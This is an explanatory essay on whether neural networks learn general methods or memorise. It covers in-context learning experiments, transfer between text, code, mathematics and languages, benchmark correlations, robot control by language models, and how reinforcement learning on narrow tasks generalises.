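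The switch to general learning was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues varied the number of tasks and trained a narrower transformer (width 64) at each setting 32 times. Nearly every run either memorised the tasks or found a general learning method. A few runs began to find the general method at about 6,000 tasks, by which point it had a lower training loss than memorising. With more tasks, every run found it. Because the network's capacity was fixed, each added task made memorising harder.

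A transformer trained only on scrambled digits could also classify other kinds of image. After seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it classified the next one correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a simple classifier trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples. On small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the transformer scored only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. It had learned a fairly general method for classifying images, but the method was not powerful enough to learn a difficult subject from so few examples.

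Kirsch and colleagues compared different types of network and found that working memory, meaning the information a network can carry forward from earlier examples, mattered more than the number of parameters. Networks with similar amounts of working memory learned about equally well, even though their parameter counts were very different. Parameters let a network memorise many tasks, but to learn a new task it needs working memory to keep what the examples have shown so far.

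Training on more tasks did not always help, because it also made the general method harder to find. With 65,536 tasks, the loss barely changed for about 35,000 steps, then dropped sharply. Before the drop, the network learned small quirks of its training data and became slightly worse on new tasks. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, and some networks trained on a very large number of tasks were still on it when training ended at 50,000 steps.

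Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same arrangement of labels in a fraction of the training examples. The network first memorised this easy case and then learned the general method. The researchers suspect that language and other natural data contain many such easy cases. If so, a narrow solution may sometimes be a step towards a general one.

### How many tasks are enough?

In that experiment, the network learned the general method when that method had the lower training loss. Networks can also learn the general method when its training loss is higher, as Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their tasks were like working out the prices in a shop from a few receipts. Each task had a hidden list of eight prices, which could be negative. Each example gave the quantities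 in a basket and the total plus a random error. The network saw up to 16 baskets and predicted each total from the basket's quantities and the earlier examples.

The training data contain a fixed number of price lists, M, with fresh baskets every time. One way to predict the totals is to assume that no other lists exist. This method takes an average of the M lists, giving each a weight proportional to

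exp(−Σ (y − w·x)² / 2σ²)

where w is the list, x the quantities in an earlier basket, y its total, and σ² the variance of the errors. Lists that fit the earlier totals well get most of the weight. No other method has a lower expected training loss, but this one does badly when the true list is not among the M.

The general alternative, ridge regression, estimates the prices directly:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

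Here X contains the quantities from all the earlier baskets, y contains their totals, and I is the identity matrix. This is the best method for new lists drawn from the same overall distribution. It does slightly worse on the training lists because it doesn't use the fact that there are only M of them.

When trained on up to about 64 lists, an eight-layer transformer with a width of 128 behaved as if only those lists existed. With more lists, it behaved more like ridge regression. After training on 32,768 lists, it did about as well as ridge regression, even on lists far from any it had seen. The method that considers only the training lists still did much worse with that many, so the transformer did not succeed just because the training lists covered every possibility.

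Raventós and colleagues locate the threshold by checking what happens when a network trains for longer on the same lists. Below the threshold, it becomes more like the narrow method, and above it, more like ridge regression. They got these results:

| Network | Threshold number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | Between 2,048 and 4,096 |
| 8 layers, width 128 | Between 16,384 and 32,768 |

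The larger network had the higher threshold, as one would expect if it had more room to store separate tasks. But extra width made no difference once the network was large enough. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the network less accurate.

The threshold rose slowly as the lists got longer, from about 2^14 tasks for eight prices to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. Doubling the number of prices therefore only doubled the number of tasks required, whereas the number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. These results suggest that a tiny sample of tasks may be enough, at least when one method works for every task, even though Ngo doubted that developers could ever provide the full variety. The variety has to come from new tasks, because below the threshold, more data about the same tasks made the network worse at new ones.

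### Can a general method disappear again?

If memorising the tasks gives a lower training loss, networks might eventually memorise them with enough training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) observed this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained transformers on three kinds of problem, including the regression problem that Raventós and colleagues used. With a moderate number of tasks, the networks first learned the general method and then slowly replaced it with one that fitted only the training tasks.

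They explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The balance is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly the network learns. If η is well below zero, the network behaves like the general method, and if it is well above zero, like the memorising one. At first N is small, so the complexity penalty matters more. As training continues, the small advantage in loss accumulates and eventually outweighs the penalty. A larger number of tasks raises C, because there is more to memorise.

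Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

For example, if α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the general method last four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to part of their data and could then predict the networks' outputs very closely, even for numbers of tasks and amounts of training outside the fitted data. Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more.

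Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. This challenges part of what Raventós and colleagues concluded, which was that above the threshold, networks only become more like the general method, even after four times as much training. On Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the threshold partly reflects how long researchers train the networks. However, once there are so many tasks that both methods make almost the same predictions, ΔL is close to zero and memorising might never take over.

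The regression problem reverses the order seen in grokking, where a network memorises first and the rule later replaces memorisation. In modular arithmetic, memorising is quicker to learn, but both solutions get every training example right, so the penalty on parameters eventually favours the more efficient rule. In the regression problem, the general method is quicker to learn, but memorising eventually replaces it because it predicts the training data slightly better. The solution a network learns first is therefore a poor guide to the one it will have after much longer training.

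*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports on the internal workings of networks during this kind of change. The researchers gave a two-layer transformer two labelled handwritten characters, followed by an unlabelled third of the same type as one of them. The network could copy the label from the matching example, a method that also works for labels it has never paired with that character. But each of the 12,800 types of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels.

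The researchers tested the network by swapping the two labels. Early in training, it followed the swapped labels, so it was learning from its input. Later it ignored the swap and gave the label it had memorised, but it could do this only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. Both methods were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, before memorisation completely replaced learning from the input.

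The two methods competed for the first layer but shared circuits in the second, and this sharing helped the general method appear. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels in every sequence, so that memorising was useless, the network got stuck on a plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memorised labels. As with the easy cases in Kirsch's experiment, learning something narrow made the general method easier to learn.

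They also found a way to make the general method last. In the original data, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character, which made the match harder to recognise. When they used exactly the same drawing, copying from the input was no longer at a disadvantage, and the network kept doing it. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, where in-context learning otherwise started to fade, though much more slowly. So a general method can last even when other methods work, but it has to be quick to learn and do about as well as they do on the training data.

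### What carries over to large models?

The numbers from these experiments probably do not carry over to language models. Even between two small transformers, the threshold for the same regression problem differed by a factor of about eight, and Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them. Developers therefore cannot use the threshold of 8,192 scrambled digit tasks to decide how varied a language model's training data should be. The finding that variety matters is more likely to carry over, because it held for several kinds of problem and is what we would expect from the compression argument.

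Sudden changes like grokking may be less common in large models. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter there too, but predicting text requires many different circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Some will be quick to learn and others slow, with many partly general ones in between. The sharp change in modular arithmetic depends on a gap between memorised answers and the full rule, so a model could improve gradually where there is no such gap.

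Grokking also usually requires many passes through the same data, whereas developers have trained some large language models for less than one full pass. However, *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that language models trained on repeated data got worse after an initial peak and later improved again. The paper compares this with grokking but leaves open whether the cause is the same.

It is harder to tell whether general methods fade in large models. Large models have more room to memorise, which should make a general method fade sooner, but they also train on far more varied data, which should make it last longer. Text often repeats names and phrases exactly, which may help in-context learning last, as it did when Singh and colleagues repeated the same drawing. Weight decay may help too. Varma and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which in-context learning stayed strong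 with weight decay but faded without it.

The general solutions in these experiments are also much narrower than general intelligence. Kirsch's transformer could learn to classify new kinds of image, but only from short sequences and in a fixed format. In every case, the researchers chose a family of tasks that a single method could solve and tested whether the network found that method. They did not test whether training on many families helps with a family of a different kind. A network that has passed the threshold in the regression problem can work out almost any list of eight prices. But if the shop gave a discount to customers who bought two of the same item, ridge regression would predict the wrong totals, however many price lists the network had trained on.

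## Does pretraining on rich data produce general ability?

A large language model trains on text about nearly everything people write about, from tax law to football. The claim that this produces general ability could mean that varied data gives a model many skills, that learning one skill helps it with others, or that the model becomes able to do things its data did not cover. The first can be true without the other two. For example, a model trained on books about chess and cookery might play chess and suggest recipes without either skill helping the other, and still be very bad at bridge.

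### Why does varied text leave few narrow options?

A network cannot memorise all of a large dataset, which would be the narrowest way to predict its text. Song and Ye's small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 40 million parameters could store about 31 million bits. For *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues pretrained networks of this size on 24 billion characters of text. English carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so the text contained over 700 times as much information as such a network could store.

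Memorising a passage lowers the loss only if the passage comes up again. A model like GPT-3 trains on less than one full pass through its text, so most passages are new to it. Its training loss therefore measures how well it predicts new text, and gradient descent favours whatever carries over from one passage to the next. Models still memorise famous poems and standard software licences, because these appear many times.

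So a model can't memorize a table of answers for most of the data, but it might be able to learn a huge collection of heuristics. It could learn one set for recipes and another for contracts. The more such tasks there are, the more space it can save by sharing parts between them.

How much a skill lowers the loss also depends on how often it is useful. Suppose that one word in a million depends on long division, and a model that can't divide has an extra loss of 5 on each of those words. Learning long division perfectly would lower its average loss by only 0.000005. Pretraining therefore most strongly favours skills that help with a lot of text. A model is more likely to learn a rare skill if it can build that skill mostly from parts it already uses for common ones.

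### What did GPT-3 change?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but after seeing a few examples in its input, it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums. This changed some people's views on how carefully developers would have to design training environments. Rohin Shah had expected AGI to take longer than many others working on deep learning did, and the hard paths hypothesis was one of his main reasons. GPT-3's generality made him think it more likely that designing an environment would not be too hard, and he moved his AGI forecasts earlier.

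GPT-3 had shifted Ngo's view in the same direction, but he still found it plausible that a model trained on language alone would stop improving before it could reason. Shah did not rule out that larger models of the same kind would learn to reason, though he also doubted that predicting text was enough.

Language models can now reason well enough to prove difficult theorems, so they did not plateau before reaching that level. However, developers supplemented pretraining with reinforcement learning and worked solutions written by experts, so this success does not settle Ngo's doubt about training on language alone.

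*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned (trained on a smaller, more specific set of data) without any pretraining. Some learned to write coherent solutions to competition mathematics problems and others learned to write programs, but in every case, models fine-tuned on one of these subjects failed at the other. Even a large network can therefore learn a demanding subject and remain narrow, which is good evidence that the breadth of language models comes from the breadth of their data.

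### How much does reading text help with code?

If learning one thing helps with another, a model that has learned the first should need less data to learn the second. Hernandez and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, measured this for English text and the programming language Python. They trained some transformers only on Python, and others on text and then on Python. They then estimated how much extra Python the first group would have needed to do as well as the second. When Python data was scarce, this quantity, the "effective data transferred", was roughly

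D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

A network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python gives

D_T = 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

By this formula, pretraining on text was worth about 470 times as much Python as the network received. The paper's graph for the same case shows a figure closer to 1,000, so the formula is only approximate. With ten times as much Python, the multiple falls to about 72. Larger networks also gained more from pretraining. Making a network ten times larger increased the effective data transferred about as much as giving it 100 times as much Python.

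Some of the web text probably contained Python, which could have made transfer look stronger than it was. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if 0.3% of their pretraining text had been Python. To check whether hidden Python explained this, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining text. If hidden Python were the explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the rest of the text.

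Transfer was still a poor substitute for training on the task itself. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained networks on a mixture that was half text and half code in other programming languages. For the same 40-million-parameter network, the formula gives about 546 million characters, less than four times the figure for text alone. They had expected the other programming languages to help more, and recommended training entirely on the data of interest where possible.

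Pretraining on text could even hurt. Among the smallest networks, with about a million parameters, pretrained ones did worse than those trained only on Python once there were over 100 million characters of Python to train on. They failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network of their size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", because the parameters seemed to have set in a form that training could no longer change enough. However, they had not adjusted their training settings for fine-tuning, and they warned that large networks might behave differently.

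*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal at a larger scale, in models with 2 billion parameters trained to predict text in a single language. Models that started from a multilingual model did better at first, but those that started from scratch overtook them after between 144 and 283 billion tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the language.

A general starting point therefore helps most when data about the task is scarce, as it usually is, since few tasks have billions of words written about them. When data is abundant, a model trained only on the task may do better.

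### Do code and mathematics help each other?

Several research groups have reported that training on code improves reasoning on tasks unrelated to programming. According to *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the usual explanation is that code is more consistent and less ambiguous than ordinary language, and builds complex things out of simple parts. If this explanation is right, coding would be a good example of one skill supporting many others.

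Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for such effects in 52 publicly available models with between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. Part of a model's loss on a benchmark (a standard test) shrinks as training data increases. They described this part as

B · D^(−β)

where D is the amount of data, B is a constant, and β measures how quickly more data helps. They let β depend on how much of the data came from each of eight subjects. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, β was 0.45 for models trained on one full mixture of data but only 0.18 when developers had removed the code. Doubling the data would reduce this part of the loss by 27% with code in the mixture and by 12% without it.

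Surprisingly, mathematics data had an even larger estimated effect per token on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, than code did. Code and mathematics together helped more than the sum of their separate effects, and so did code and science. Books and mathematics interfered with each other, and books and encyclopedias slowed progress on programming.

These are correlations among models that differ in many other ways, so Hamidieh and colleagues also trained small models. For each of three benchmarks and two model sizes, they compared the mixture their formula predicted to be best with the one it predicted to be worst. The predicted best mixture did better in all six comparisons. But on a test of following instructions, the smaller model did even better with equal amounts of every subject. The predicted best mixtures for programming contained a lot of code, so much of their advantage came from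 direct practice.

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion with a more controlled experiment. They built a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without pure code, meaning programs stripped of comments and explanations. The total amount of training was the same, so the models without code saw more of everything else. Including code improved programming but lowered mathematics scores by 14% on average. Scores barely changed on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell by 47% on OlympiadBench, which contains much harder problems.

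Including mathematics data in training raised scores by 37% on competitive programming problems from the website Codeforces, but lowered them by 17% on CRUXEval, a test of working out what a given program does.

Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies found wider benefits because those studies counted web pages and tutorials as code. Such material mixes programs with explanations in ordinary language, and Zhao and colleagues kept it in the training data for all their models. This difference may also explain why their results conflict with those of Hamidieh and colleagues, whose eight subjects did not include a separate category for mixed material.

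The amount of training was also fixed, so if code made up 20% of the data, removing it would allow a quarter more of every other subject, including mathematics. The 14% drop therefore means that code was less useful for mathematics than the data that replaced it. It doesn't show that learning to program damages mathematical ability. Testing that would require comparing models trained on the same amount of mathematics.

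Text with explicit reasoning seems to have helped more. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary mathematics data with clearly structured samples, such as solutions divided into cases and steps. Mathematics scores rose by about 18% on average, while programming scores fell by about 1%. The gains were on difficult problems, and scores on the easier problems in GSM8K fell by 6%. So the benefit came from a particular way of presenting reasoning.

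Transfer is also hard to predict from how easily a model learns a subject. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30% of a model's pretraining data and found that more data about a task detectably affected performance on that task in only 14 of 27 cases. Ranking groups of tasks by how well the model learned them gave a different order from ranking them by how much they helped with code.

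### When do languages get in each other's way?

Languages are a good test for negative transfer because researchers can add them to the training data one at a time. According to *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), earlier work found that adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first, especially with languages that have little text, but eventually makes the model worse at all of them. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality".

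Longpre and colleagues studied whether training on one language helps a model learn another, using 774 training runs. In one experiment, they recorded the loss of a model trained on 42 billion tokens of a single language, then counted how many tokens a model needed to reach the same loss when half its data came from a second language. If it needed 84 billion, it had still trained on 42 billion tokens of the first language, so the second had neither helped nor hurt, and the pair scored 0. The pair would score 0.5 if the model needed only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needed 105 billion.

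The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so interference was common even between similar languages. Some pairs, such as Spanish and Portuguese, did help each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But the benefit often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with how much it gained in return.

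For models trained on many languages, they fitted the loss on each language with

L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are constants. The positive exponent on K in the second term means that each new language makes it harder to fit everything into the same network. The negative exponent in the third means that each language needs slightly less data when there are more of the others.

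A model that covers four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much data in total. Four separate models would need four times as many parameters between them. This directly supports the argument that shared parts save space. The saving in training computation is much smaller, since the shared model needs about 3.8 times as much (1.4 × 2.74), compared with four times for the separate models.

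Sharing parts between languages doesn't guarantee that a model can use in one language what it has learned in another. For example, it may learn a fact in English but be unable to answer a question about it in Arabic. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested a method that replaces random words with their translations, which is meant to make models represent both languages in the same way. The method did not appear to make models share knowledge between English and Arabic, even when it replaced up to half the words in up to 60% of the documents.

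### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, as we would expect if general ability lies behind many skills. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for weighted sums of benchmark scores that accounted for as much of the variation between models as possible. A single sum accounted for about half of it, with positive and fairly similar weights for tests as different as programming, advanced mathematics and video games.

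Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into one capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, much as chess websites rate both players and puzzles. A model's capability score predicts its scores on the separate benchmarks well. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, so whether two benchmarks covered similar subjects mattered surprisingly little.

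Epoch AI acknowledges that part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose that models get 10 points better each year at both translating poetry and reading X-rays, for unrelated reasons. The two scores might be uncorrelated among models released in the same year, but they would still be strongly correlated across five years of models, because newer models do better on both.

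Even among models of the same age, a common factor in benchmark scores has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and improving it makes a model better at everything. If the contingent explanation is right, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, so a common factor does not prove a common mechanism, as with *g* in animals.

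In the deep world, models become broad because gradient descent finds solutions that help with many tasks. In the contingent world, gradient descent may find only a separate solution for each task, and models become broad because developers choose broad training data to satisfy the market.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern. Some models were unusually good at using a computer to get work done, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline statistically significant. Epoch AI thought developers' heavy spending on specialised data for particular industries was stronger evidence, because it would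 be less necessary if improvement in one area spread to the rest. But developers might spend this way even if improvement did spread widely.

Epoch AI suggests that a better test would take an unusual skill that developers had not trained for and check whether it improves with general capability. Such a test is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

### Can a language model control a robot?

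Until recently, few language models could control a robot. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google researchers showed in 2022 that a language model could break a job into steps for a robot, such as first fetching a rag to clean up a spill. But the model could not work out how to move the arm, so the robot needed separate software for that. In 2023 they took a language model that could also process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations, and it learned to output the movements itself.

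Later developers trained models on more varied data. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a model trained on a mix of robot data, language and images. Its robot could clean a kitchen in a home that was not in the training data. This is evidence that a robot model can work in new surroundings, although its developers had prepared it to clean kitchens.

General language models have since learned to control robots more directly. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that these models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to. Williams reports that it briefly topped a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models including π0.5. It was too slow for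 most real uses because it paused for seconds to reason between movements.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

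Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test is good evidence of adaptability, because the models had to learn from a few attempts and then handle new scenes, but it also shows that their adaptability is uneven across tasks.

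*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, compared the robot skills of 21 language models with their scores on 13 programming benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81. This fits the idea that programming skill carries over to controlling robots, though the two skills are closely related here, since these models control a robot by writing code. We can't tell from these scores whether the models learned to control robots from general data.

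The newest leaders did much better than their programming scores predicted. In Playground's ratings, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the trend set by models released before October, or about nine times the odds. Also accounting for general capability reduced the gap only to 362 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, was much better at programming than its predecessor but stayed close to the trend.

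Playground suggests that some developers have begun fine-tuning their models specifically for robots, but its public results cannot confirm this. If so, the older models are better evidence of transfer than the newer, more capable ones, because the older models' robot skills rose with their programming skills, apparently without much robot-specific training. The latest jump in robot skills would then be an example of Epoch AI's contingent world, in which developers add a skill to a general model through targeted training.

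## Does reinforcement learning on narrow tasks generalise?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning on tasks they choose. The reward depends only on success at those tasks, so narrow solutions are available more often than in pretraining. They were also available to the systems that mastered Go and StarCraft. How far the resulting skills carry over to other tasks seems to depend mainly on how varied the training tasks are, what the model learned in pretraining, and how easily it can earn the reward with a shortcut.

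### Can varied games produce a general agent?

DeepMind tested the effect of variety with agents that had no pretraining on text. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the landscape and the rules of each game. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a black cube. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other player, whose goal is to stay out of sight.

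The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. It earned at least some reward in every new test task that a human could solve, and it could play capture the flag, which was not among its training games. It relied on behaviours that were useful in many games but rarely ideal for any of them. When it had no method for reaching a goal, for instance, it tried different actions until it detected that it had succeeded.

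The agent needed tasks of suitable difficulty as well as variety, because most randomly generated tasks were too hard or too easy to learn from. The training process therefore kept selecting tasks that suited the agent's current level. When the researchers removed this step but kept the same space of possible tasks, the agent's performance on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

In XLand, an agent could succeed by following its goal with familiar skills. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next version, which required learning during the task. It added rules that the agent might not be able to see. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, had to discover such rules by experiment. It had several trials at each task and could remember earlier ones,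 but its parameters stayed fixed.

AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. One task that people could solve but AdA could not involved using one object to move another, which almost never came up in XLand.

The researchers then reduced the variety by training some agents on a pool of 200 million tasks and others on 25 billion. Agents with the larger pool did better on new tasks, especially the ones they found hardest, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks. The 200 million tasks were too few because they combined only 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, so agents met the same landscapes and games repeatedly. These results agree with the experiments on small networks, in which larger networks needed more tasks before they stopped memorising.

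AdA is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce adaptability, which is harder to achieve than a large set of skills. But its adaptability was limited to XLand, where the controls, the physics and the kinds of object never changed.

### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

Language models start reinforcement learning with much broader knowledge than AdA had. Developers often train them on mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects by comparing two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of problems. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce correct solutions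 from a larger model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
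| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and planning. But supervised fine-tuning made the model much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning barely changed that ability and also improved programming. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 publicly available models, although those models also differed in other ways.

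Reinforcement learning has an advantage partly because it does less damage than training a model to copy another model's solutions. The model learns from solutions it wrote itself, so training can raise its score by making it use its better methods more often. Copying another model's solutions requires it to change its writing in many ways unrelated to getting the answer right. In line with this, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words less, and that the words it did affect mostly marked steps in reasoning, such as "but" and "so".

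Some of the gains may also be superficial. The original model's very low scores on planning and conversation suggest that it often failed to give answers in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, trained a model to produce mathematical counterexamples that software could check, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of ordinary mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of the first increase came from learning the answer format, so the last ten points are better evidence that a skill carried over. This supports Huan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning transfers better, but suggests that comparisons with an untrained model can exaggerate how much better.

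### Which subjects benefit from practice at others?

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning on six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which was mostly predicting a program's output. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another subject. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the models were trained on that subject.

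Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining data contain a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so the model already has the relevant skills and almost any reinforcement learning can bring them out.

The way these models learn makes this plausible. In GRPO, the method that both Huan and Cheng used, a model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage, which is

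A = (r − r̄) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the average reward for all attempts at that problem, and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. The successful attempts have an advantage of about 1.7, and the others about −0.6. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

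A model that solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.16%. Reinforcement learning therefore works much better on skills that the model already shows at least occasionally after pretraining.

Cheng and colleagues found some support for this when they gave models many attempts at each problem and counted how often at least one was right. On AIME, a mathematics contest, the smaller trained model lost its advantage over the original model when both had 64 attempts. Training had mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

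But models also learned some new skills from reinforcement learning. In zebra puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Training on all six subjects allowed models to solve puzzles that the original models had not solved even with many attempts. The smaller of these trained models scored 39%, compared with 1% or less for three similar models whose reinforcement learning had covered mainly mathematics or science. So models can still improve a lot at a subject that is rare in pretraining, but they seem to need practice in that subject.

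More recent work supports the idea that reinforcement learning brings out skills from pretraining. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model judging the answers, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics problems. This result would be hard to explain if the mathematics training had mostly taught new mathematics. On open-ended requests, however, rewards for checkable answers soon stopped helping, and models needed a judge's rewards.

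There is less agreement about which subjects benefit. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares guaranteed levels of performance rather than raw scores. By this measure, training on mathematics helped with every other subject, but training on the others did little for mathematics or made it worse. Cheng and colleagues, however, had found that mathematics benefited easily from training on other subjects. The difficulty of the tests may explain some of this difference, because in their experiments such training improved scores mainly on the easier mathematics tests.

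Concentrating training on one difficult skill can also reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mainly hard ones, the smaller model's score on AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Models trained on all six subjects together did about as well in each subject as models trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. This is strong evidence for breadth but weaker evidence for adaptability. On two general tests outside the six subjects, the larger model trained on all six matched or beat the closest comparable models, but the smaller one scored slightly below the best of them.

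### What do purchases of training environments show?

AI companies now train models in thousands of "environments", such as copies of a website or a spreadsheet program, each with tasks and a way to grade them. In early 2026, Chris Barber and JS Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. A task usually cost between $200 and $2,000, and a good copy of the messaging program Slack could cost about $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. If models generalise well, it is not obvious why they need so much practice on specific tasks.

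Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks current models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

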